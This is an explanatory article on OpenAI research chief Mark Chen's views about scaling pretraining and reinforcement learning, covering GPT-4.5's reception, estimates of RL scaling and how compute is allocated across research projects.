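# Mark Chen on pretraining and reinforcement learning as routes to AI progress

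## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the dispute over scaling before GPT-4.5

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His opinions on how AI models improve matter because he helps decide what OpenAI tries next. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 research projects in a spreadsheet. Compute, meaning time on the chips that train and run models, is allocated according to that ranking.

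Chen thinks pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is still worth further investment. In his view, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, adds to pretraining without replacing it. He thinks compute is what labs lack. By early 2025, many people in and around the industry thought he was wrong about pretraining.

### How the two kinds of training work

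A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, which is why Chen also calls the process unsupervised learning. The resulting model is called a base model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits.

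Pretraining is meant to lower a score called the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and the model makes three predictions. After "I" it gives "really" a probability of 0.10, after "I really" it gives "like" 0.50, and after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, about 2.00, is the loss on this sentence. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the loss drops to about 1.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this on real text, because people do not always finish a sentence the same way.

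Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to increase its expected score on a task rather than to match human text. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes out several attempts, each with its working, and a checker marks the final answers. The training program then changes the parameters so that the token sequences in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Pretraining provides a correction at every token, whereas an RL attempt of several thousand tokens may receive only a single mark at the end. If the model never gets the problem right, there is no successful attempt to reinforce, so RL depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

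In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that pretraining gives models knowledge of the world and that RL teaches them to reason with it and "chain little insights together". He said RL has done best in mathematics and computer science, and conceded that it is harder to apply to work such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about a piece, so there is no reliable score to train on.

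### What a scaling law predicts

The case for spending more on pretraining rests on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured at OpenAI. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For training runs that split compute well between model size and data, Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The table applies this to a hypothetical model with a starting loss of 3.00.

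| Compute | Loss | Fall from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | |
| 10× | 2.67 | 11% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 21% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 29% |

Each row has 11% lower loss than the row above and uses ten times the compute. If cost rises in proportion to compute and the first run costs $5 million, the next three cost $50 million, $500 million and $5 billion. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The law can therefore hold exactly, with no wall, while each equal percentage gain becomes ten times more expensive. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote of "diminishing returns".

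Lower loss does not by itself show that the gains are worth the money, because people buy models for what they can do. Part of the loss reflects real unpredictability in language, which training cannot remove, so there is a floor below which loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that as a model gets close to that floor, even a small further drop might bring a significant improvement in quality. They left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on tasks that people care about.

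Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated their finding with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute on far less text. The new approach made pretraining more efficient but required much more data, since a hundredfold increase in compute now called for about ten times as much text.

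"Scaling continues" can mean two things, and people arguing about a wall often switch between them. It can mean that a fixed training method stays on its curve, so that when the lab adds compute, the loss falls to the value predicted from a and b. Or it can mean that the trend across successive models continues because researchers keep finding better methods. A better method has its own curve, with a lower a, which reduces the loss at every budget, or a higher b, which makes the curve fall more steeply. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports a recipe more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss by 11%, the same as a tenfold larger budget.

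The first claim can fail while the second holds. A recipe may run out of suitable text and stop following its curve, and a new recipe may then restore the trend. The second claim is harder to test because it partly depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and a fitted formula can't predict when they will happen.

### The bet on reasoning

OpenAI's own bet on a new method was a project code-named Strawberry, which focused on training after pretraining. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* recounts that researchers had known since a 2022 paper that models do better when they write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps towards an answer. Strawberry built on this finding and set out to train models to do this well and at length. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* presents the project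 as a merger of language models with the kind of deep RL behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had made the bet more than two years earlier, which puts it in 2023 at the latest, and that it was "very unpopular" inside the company at the time. Pretraining was working, and so was post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. On Latent Space, he summed up his colleagues' question as "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, among others, with the conviction to continue, and said that even then it took a lot of steering to persuade the whole company.

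Chen gave both accounts after the bet on reasoning had succeeded, and a story about overcoming doubters suits a research chief who wants to be known for bold choices. But the doubters had a decent argument. Managers could use pretraining's scaling curve to estimate roughly how much the next tenfold increase in compute would improve a model. Reasoning had no such curve yet, and it used chips that could have gone to pretraining, the proven method.

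OpenAI released an early version of the first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The gains were large where answers are easy to check. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved an average of 12% of the problems on the AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. On some natural-language tasks, human judges did not prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the improvement to the new training method rather than a large increase in training compute.

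The announcement also supplied the curve that the project had lacked. Accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more RL, and it also rose when the model had more time to think before answering. Both charts put compute on a logarithmic scale, so here too each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. This was attractive in the autumn of 2024, when confidence in pretraining was slipping. By Chen's account, however, OpenAI had bet on RL while pretraining was working well, which does not support the easy conclusion that the company took up RL because pretraining was finished.

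### The case for a wall by February 2025

The most discouraging press reports about pretraining concerned an OpenAI model code-named Orion. Adam Gordon Bell recounts them in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, from the software podcast CoRecursive. OpenAI began training the model in mid-2023, intending it to be GPT-5, and reportedly spent $500 million on the first attempt. The model was better than GPT-4, but the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and OpenAI eventually released it as GPT-4.5.

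It is hard to say how much these reports prove. Under the power law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, so anyone hoping for another leap would have been disappointed even if the law held. A wall in the strict sense would mean that Orion's loss was above the curve OpenAI had fitted to its earlier models. The reports covered how good the model seemed and what it cost, and OpenAI had published no loss figures that would settle the point. They were better evidence that another large run would not be worth the money than that the scaling law had failed.

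Sutskever's argument went deeper because it named a cause. By December 2024 he had left OpenAI, and he told an audience at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference, that pretraining as people knew it would unquestionably end. There is only one internet, as CoRecursive sums up his reasoning, and it is not growing. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows why that would bite:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

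E is the minimum loss set by language itself, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens; the other letters are fitted constants. A larger model shrinks the second term, but if D cannot grow, the third term stays the same no matter how many chips a lab buys. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens, and using ten thousand times its compute with the same ratio of tokens to parameters would take about 140 trillion.

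This is a serious argument about a fixed method of pretraining. Sutskever spoke of pretraining "as we know it", which leaves room for methods that learn more from the same text or find usable data elsewhere. Chen credits him, among others, with the push for reasoning, so the talk was hardly pessimistic about AI progress in general. But it does conflict with Chen's view that pretraining in particular could still produce further gains.

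Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, had been predicting trouble for scaling since March 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeated his original argument that scaling laws are observations rather than universal laws like gravity, and may stop holding, as Moore's Law on the growth of computer chips arguably did, and that they track skill at predicting words rather than the comprehension that real intelligence would need. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had answered the 2022 version with "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". By late 2024 Marcus could quote industry leaders who were also cautious about scaling. The investor Marc Andreessen said in November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and in December Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,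 said that scaling laws were not physical laws and that some scepticism was healthy.

Marcus was right that the scaling laws are only empirical regularities. Kaplan and colleagues, who found them, had already written that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws and that the trends must level off eventually. But knowing that a regularity is empirical isn't enough to predict when it will break. Moore's Law, which Marcus himself used as a comparison, held for decades before it broke down.

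His second point is stronger. Marcus noted that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made things up. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining by an unchanged method, an exponent of 0.05 would predict a loss about 13% lower. The scaling law does not predict whether that reduction would stop a model from making up earthquakes, one of the errors Marcus had found in Grok 3's output. But his main target was the belief that more data and more chips would by themselves produce artificial general intelligence, and a lab that had been investing in a second method since 2023 or earlier was not relying on that belief alone.

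Marcus did not think reinforcement learning would make up for the limits of pretraining. He argued that the labs were all showing off reasoning models on mathematics and code because they could generate large amounts of verified data in those fields, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to open-ended real-world problems.

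## GPT-4.5 and the case for scaling both methods, February to October 2025

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Hours before the launch, Chen argued in an interview that the model showed there was no scaling wall. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, quotes him calling it "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Chen said the model was the next order of magnitude in pretraining and that OpenAI was seeing the same returns as before. He added that OpenAI could now scale both pretraining and reasoning, and that GPT-5 might combine them.

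Chen's "order of magnitude" covered efficiency improvements as well as compute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) likewise credits the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations". GPT-4.5 therefore shows at most that the trend across successive models continued, which is the looser meaning of scaling. It did not test the stricter meaning, that GPT-4's recipe would stay on its curve with ten times the compute.

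Chen attributed the gap of nearly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's focus on reasoning. That can only be part of the explanation, because a project the size of GPT-4.5 would have been slow even without the work on reasoning. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises a conversation that OpenAI later filmed with the people who trained the model. They had started about two years earlier, knowing that a big new cluster of chips was coming, and the work took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

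Chen's response to reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the run was better supported. He said that the company did this with all its large models, to diagnose problems and intervene. The team also said that a run almost never starts without bugs. Restarts are therefore poor evidence that scaling had failed. In this run, a fault in a simple summation in PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, had been causing several problems that looked unrelated.

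### Testing "the same returns"

Kantrowitz had asked whether, at this size, "similar amounts of compute" and data still brought the same returns. If the power law holds, equal amounts bring smaller returns each time, because each further 11% fall in loss takes ten times as much extra compute as the last. Chen must have meant that multiplying compute and data by the same factor still brought the same returns. On that reading, he was saying that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4.5's performance from its earlier models and that the forecast was correct.

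At the time, OpenAI published nothing that would let an outsider check this. The launch post includes benchmark scores and preference tests but no loss curve, compute figure or parameter count, and OpenAI did not publish the forecast.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show how useful the model would be. Chen made this point later in 2025 on episode 7 of *Tech Unheard*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm. He said OpenAI could predict a model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) at a given scale, but not the abilities that would come with it. Nobody had known beforehand that GPT-2's perplexity would be low enough for it to write coherent paragraphs.

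Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, imagines a lab that trains a model on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes. The model's loss on that mixture would keep falling, but its practical abilities would hardly improve. Ord suspects that something similar happens once a lab has trained a model on most of the books ever written and starts adding more Reddit comments. He doesn't dispute that loss stayed on trend, but he questions whether each tenfold increase is still worth as much.

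One attempt at an outside check favours Chen. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a 2025 blog post, fits a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It then extends the curve to GPT-4.5, assuming ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 falls on or above the trend, which is decent evidence against a collapse in returns. However, the compute figures are estimates, and the scores come from finished models that have been through post-training. A reader pointed out under the post that post-training had improved between generations and may have focused more on the tests themselves, so nobody outside OpenAI could separate its contribution from that of the base model.

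### What the larger model was better at

The launch post compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| Multilingual MMLU (academic knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
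| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

These results fit Chen's remark that GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models were smart in different ways. GPT-4.5 knew far more than o3-mini but was much worse at mathematics and coding.

He also said that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o "by a margin of 60%" for everyday use and at a rate of almost 70% for productivity and knowledge work. The launch post gives lower figures, with testers preferring GPT-4.5 on 57.0% of everyday queries, 63.2% of professional ones and 56.8% of creative ones, according to the labels in DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*. Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* lists 70.8% for professional queries, which is close to Chen's figure, so he may have been quoting a different set of results. But *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, a blog post written at the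 launch, already gives the range of 56.8% to 63.2%.

"Margin" was the wrong word in any case, because a model that wins 60 out of 100 comparisons has a margin of 20 points. At 57% the margin is 14 points, and in everyday use testers still chose the older and far cheaper model more than four times in ten. The comparisons also do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 new post-training, using data derived from smaller models, to improve its conversation and its grasp of what users want.

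### Reception and withdrawal

As Altman had warned, GPT-4.5 didn't "crush benchmarks". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o and appeared to trail Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that week. Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". In the system card, a safety document published with the model, OpenAI (2025) described it as "not a frontier model", but Kahn noted that the company deleted the line within hours. Axios (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*, took the launch as a sign that relying on size alone in pretraining was running into enormous costs, scarce data and diminishing returns.

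The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as significantly smaller than GPT-4.5 and says it did better in many areas. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also reason at length before answering, so its lead is partly evidence for RL, which Chen supported too. The comparison with Claude 3.6 Sonnet is more awkward, because that model came out before Anthropic had any reasoning model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If he is right, Anthropic had got more coding ability out of a smaller model through better data and post-training, without the new method that OpenAI was counting on.

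On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that on 14 July it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the interface developers use to build on its models. OpenAI explained in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* that the new GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*, a spokesperson said the company also wanted to prioritise building future models. GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for paying customers.

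In OpenAI's own tests, the larger GPT-4.5 still led on GPQA and matched or beat GPT-4.1 on every instruction-following test in the announcement. GPT-4.1 was well ahead on the AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 54.6% against 38.0%. One developer, commenting on the notice in OpenAI's developer forum, found GPT-4.1 "far from 4.5-preview" and concluded that size matters. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, a million tokens of input cost $75 with GPT-4.5 and $2 with GPT-4.1, and few developers would pay 37 times as much for a few points on GPQA.

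The withdrawal is therefore strong evidence about usefulness per dollar in 2025, but weak evidence about the scaling law. Chen's claim may have been entirely correct about loss and still have done little to reassure anyone deciding whether to pay for the next tenfold scale-up.

### Knowledge before reasoning

Chen also argued that reasoning depends on pretraining. "You need knowledge to build reasoning on top of," he told Kantrowitz, adding that a model can't learn reasoning from scratch. What OpenAI learned from GPT-4.5 would feed into later reasoning models.

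The weak form of this claim is hard to dispute, since RL has nothing to reinforce until a model sometimes succeeds. OpenAI had learned this from experience. In a joint interview with the venture capital firm a16z, published as *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Chen or Pachocki recalled that the company worked on RL long before it had language models, and struggled to find an environment that would anchor its systems to the real world until pretraining on human language provided one. The transcript doesn't reliably show which of them is speaking.

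The investment case depends on a stronger claim, that more pretraining produces better reasoning models. Evidence for this was limited in early 2025. o3-mini answered 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly but scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 on the AIME, so a model can evidently reason well about mathematics without knowing many facts. A direct test would have compared GPT-4.5 with a smaller model after giving both the same RL, but OpenAI released no such version of GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 team gave a reason to expect a benefit. They thought better pretraining improves a model's abilities broadly and helps it generalise, while gains from reasoning may be more confined to particular subjects.

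The same team thought the main constraint on pretraining was changing. "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce," one of them said. For parts of the training data, the limit was now how much a model could learn from the available text. The team thought there was a limit to how deep an insight the transformer, the design behind GPT models, could draw from its data, and noted that people learn from vastly less. This is close to Sutskever's diagnosis, but the team treated it as a research problem they could work through with gains of "10% here, 20% there". Such gains compound, so ten improvements of 20% make a method about six times as data-efficient.

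Chen saw RL as part of the answer. He told Arm that reasoning models can reach the same capability with less data, which matters in fields such as drug discovery, where there will never be an internet's worth of text. RL gives a lab with spare chips and little data a productive way to use those chips.

### Why RL was the better buy

In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said he saw no wall. But he said a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training compute, so each further increment requires multiplying the compute, which he called diminishing returns. Chen had described the same curve as "the same returns", but he was considering the gain from each multiplication of compute, while McGrew was considering the rising cost of each gain.

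McGrew also argued that pretraining takes longer to advance. A large run occupies a whole data centre for months, and the next step up requires a bigger data centre, which takes years to build. Reasoning was improving much faster because so many obvious improvements had yet to be made. For example, the first public version of o1, in September 2024, could not use tools such as web search while it reasoned. OpenAI had known during training that it wanted this ability, and o3 had it by April 2025.

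RL was also cheap to scale because labs had done so little of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5, pretraining cost $200 million and post-training cost $2 million. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and, in Epoch AI's judgment, be at least as useful. Epoch AI also roughly estimated that the new techniques let a lab reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason.

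This kind of bargain runs out as spending grows. Tripling a $2 million outlay four times brings it to $162 million, and a fifth tripling adds another $324 million. McGrew expected progress in reasoning to slow as the easy improvements ran out. That autumn, Transformer reported that he had written in a post that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns".

### Ord's estimate of how RL scales

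In October 2025 Ord tried to estimate how soon RL would stop giving large gains for little compute. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had included two charts of AIME scores, one plotted against RL compute and the other against compute spent on inference (running the model). Ord measured the slopes of these charts and of a later chart from the launch of o3.

| What increased | By how much | AIME score |
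|---|---|---|
| Thinking time, o1 | 100× | about 20% to 80% |
| RL compute, o1 | 100× | about 33% to 66% |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 together | 10,000× | about 26% to 88% |

Since the RL line is about half as steep, Ord concluded that RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain. A 100-fold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, and a threefold increase about as much as a tenfold one. As a check, he found that o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, which was trained with about ten times as much RL compute.

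Ord's estimate is an ingenious use of very little data, but it is less certain than its round numbers make it look. OpenAI had removed the figures from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer that each covered a factor of about 100. If you draw straight lines through his readings, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times the RL compute on the o1 chart and about 7,000 times on the later one, not 10,000. Nearly all the evidence comes from one company and one mathematics exam, where scores can't go above 100%, and o3 differed from o1 in more than the amount of RL.

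A deeper problem is that RL and thinking time are not really substitutes. Ord himself says RL taught models to make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. Without that training, a hundred times the thinking time would have helped far less. The costs also differ, because a lab pays for RL once but for inference on every query. Ord suggests that the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining alone. That increase is well worth paying for if the alternative is to triple the cost of every answer.

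Scaling RL becomes less worthwhile once a lab uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, because a tenfold increase in RL then multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord took a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4, in July 2025, as a sign that the company had already reached that point. Using other researchers' estimates of how inference trades against pretraining, he calculated that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in RL. That figure combines two rough conversion rates, so it is best taken as an indication that RL needs the larger increase, not as a precise estimate.

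Ord's companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, sets out a plausible mechanism behind the direction. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 conveys at most about 16 bits of information, whereas the single right-or-wrong mark at the end of an RL attempt conveys at most one. But some bits are more valuable than others, and learning that a proof works can be worth more than learning which of two synonyms an author chose.

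Ord concluded that labs might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and would have to rely on longer thinking time instead. That follows only if pretraining has stalled as well as RL. GPT-4.5 had shown that a much larger base model was hard to sell in 2025, when chips were scarce and RL was cheap, but both conditions could change.

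## Compute shortages and OpenAI's return to pretraining, late 2025

At a summit held by the investment firm Anti Fund in September 2025, Chen argued that labs' competition for compute mattered more than their competition for researchers, which was getting most of the press coverage (Anti Fund, 2025). An audience member had asked how a company with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars could justify data-centre deals worth hundreds of billions. Chen replied that good researchers can't be productive unless their lab has some multiple of its competitors' compute. He said he could put three times as much to work immediately, and with ten times as much "it would maybe take me two weeks".

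By his account, supplies were a bigger obstacle than money. A new data centre needs electricity, turbines, cooling equipment, processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from Korea. Labs have to secure all of these long in advance, and a lab that misses one is "completely cooked". Google was having similar trouble that autumn, although it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Google could not deploy TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly for lack of power. Signing a contract with a new data-centre supplier could take Google three years.

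Chen's figures show that OpenAI had a long queue of work, but not how much that work was worth. Researchers do not pay for their chips, so they will nearly always ask for more. A better measure of the shortage would be the value of the best project OpenAI turned down, which Chen did not give. He also had a reason to stress the shortage, since OpenAI needed investors to believe in its data centres. Still, the company backed the claim with money, committing to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

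### What competes for the chips

Until new data centres open, chips used for one job are unavailable for others, and a large pretraining run takes up the most chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Running 70,000 chips for 127 days at $2 per chip per hour, near the middle of those ranges, would cost about $430 million.

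Much of the compute in RL goes to generating the model's attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering users. Chips do this less efficiently than pretraining, so a dollar spent on RL buys fewer calculations. Individual experiments are smaller, but a lab runs hundreds of them. Serving users brings in the revenue and can't be put off until a training run finishes. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving users and took in about $3.7 billion.

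Pretraining and RL may complement each other in a finished model, as Chen says, but they compete for the same hardware. This competition hardly mattered when RL used little compute, but it becomes serious once a lab uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

### How much compute goes to exploration

Chen described how he makes these choices in an interview published on 1 December 2025. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models* (2025), it was recorded a couple of days after Google released Gemini 3, which many people considered the best model in the world. Chen talked about the regular ranking of about 300 projects, the difficulty of telling a team that OpenAI can't fund its work, and colleagues who try to get chips through "backroom deals". He said most people would be surprised that OpenAI uses more compute to explore new ideas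 than to train the model it releases.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 supports him by a wide margin. Based on financial documents that OpenAI showed to investors and journalists later saw, it puts the company's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the cost of the final runs, which directly produced released models such as GPT-4.5, at about $500 million, leaving about $4.5 billion for everything else.

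"Everything else" covers more than exploration, including generating synthetic training data, rehearsing for the final run and training models that OpenAI never released. But if even an eighth of it was exploratory in Chen's sense, exploration still cost more than the final runs. The figures are rough. The documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last months of that year, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. Chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so the gap in computation is probably smaller than the gap in spending, though none of these problems is likely to reverse a ratio of nine to one.

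The ratio is weaker evidence for Chen's claim that a commitment to exploratory research sets OpenAI apart from other big labs. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
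| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Spending most of the research budget outside the final training run seems to be normal in the industry, and is weak evidence of how adventurous a lab is. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai divides its spending much as OpenAI does.

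Jerry Tworek, a former colleague of Chen's who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models from the beginning, gave a less flattering account. He said after leaving that he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk work there. In Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, he described OpenAI and the other large AI companies as increasingly conservative. Tworek had worked on the bet that Chen holds up as proof of OpenAI's boldness, which distinguishes his complaint from those that departing employees often make. It is also compatible with Epoch AI's figures, since a lab can spend billions on experiments that only refine what it already does.

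### Half a year on pretraining

In an interview with Core Memory, Chen called Gemini 3 "a pretty good model" and said OpenAI had internal models that performed at the same level, which it would release soon and follow with better ones. He attributed this progress partly to pretraining, which he said OpenAI had been "supercharging" for the past half year. He and Pachocki had been building up the company's pretraining capability and assembling a "superstar team", and he thought OpenAI could now easily compete with Google on pretraining.

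Half a year before the interview was roughly May 2025. In February, Chen had presented GPT-4.5 as proof that scaling still worked, and in April OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw the model from its API. Chen did not say that OpenAI's pretraining had slipped, but the effort is hard to explain otherwise, because a lab has little reason to rebuild a team around work that is going well.

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that Gemini 3 owed its quality to improvements in pretraining, "an area in which OpenAI has recently struggled". The opening of her article gave no source for OpenAI's struggles. She added that many researchers consider better pretraining the key to getting models to generalise to subjects outside their training data. Altman had told OpenAI staff to expect "rough vibes".

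If the report is right about Google, pretraining is less likely to have reached a general limit, since Google faces the same finite internet as everyone else, though it also has data of its own. But outsiders see only the finished Gemini 3, so they can't separate the effects of its pretraining from those of its post-training, which was also true of GPT-4.5. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis highlighted its progress in using software tools and carrying out long tasks, such as running a simulated vending-machine business. Labs usually work on those skills in post-training. Gemini 3 therefore doesn't show how much further pretraining can go.

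In a second report, in early December, The Information wrote that Chen had told some colleagues about OpenAI's reply, a model codenamed Garlic. He said it was performing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in tests of coding and reasoning. The account comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of his remarks. Even if it is accurate, it is weak evidence that pretraining had recovered, because the tests were OpenAI's own and covered the skills that RL improves most. Altman had meanwhile declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and told colleagues that a separate reasoning model was already ahead of Gemini 3 on internal evaluations.

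### Had OpenAI stopped finishing large runs?

Patel and colleagues wrote that, after releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had produced no new frontier model from a "successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed". They did not give a source for this claim.

Without its qualifiers, the SemiAnalysis claim would be false because of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that model's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, so OpenAI finished it after releasing GPT-4o. The run was also full-scale, using tens of thousands of chips.

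With those qualifiers, the claim is defensible. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 to developers and paying ChatGPT customers, but it soon withdrew the model from the API and never made it the default for all users. For a short time, OpenAI also stated in the system card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. Whether the run was "successful" depends on the test, because it produced a model that was better than GPT-4o on most measures but at a price few customers would pay.

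Patel and colleagues made this claim while arguing that Google's chips had passed a test that OpenAI, which relies mainly on Nvidia's, had not. They presented the gap since GPT-4o as a sign of how hard the technical problem was. GPT-4.5 does not fit that reading well, because OpenAI did train it on Nvidia's chips. The problem came afterwards, when the model proved too expensive to serve for what it offered.

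### A limit or neglect

OpenAI's pretraining may have fallen behind because the method had hit a limit. GPT-4.5's developers had been short of useful text, and McGrew had told Sequoia Capital that pretraining was bringing diminishing returns. On this account, OpenAI moved its effort to RL because more pretraining no longer improved its models enough.

OpenAI may instead have neglected pretraining. The company was busy with reasoning models, and Epoch AI assumes that it built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o and its smaller version rather than on a new base model. A lab that keeps adding RL to an old base model can improve its models quickly for a while without noticing that its pretraining methods have stopped advancing.

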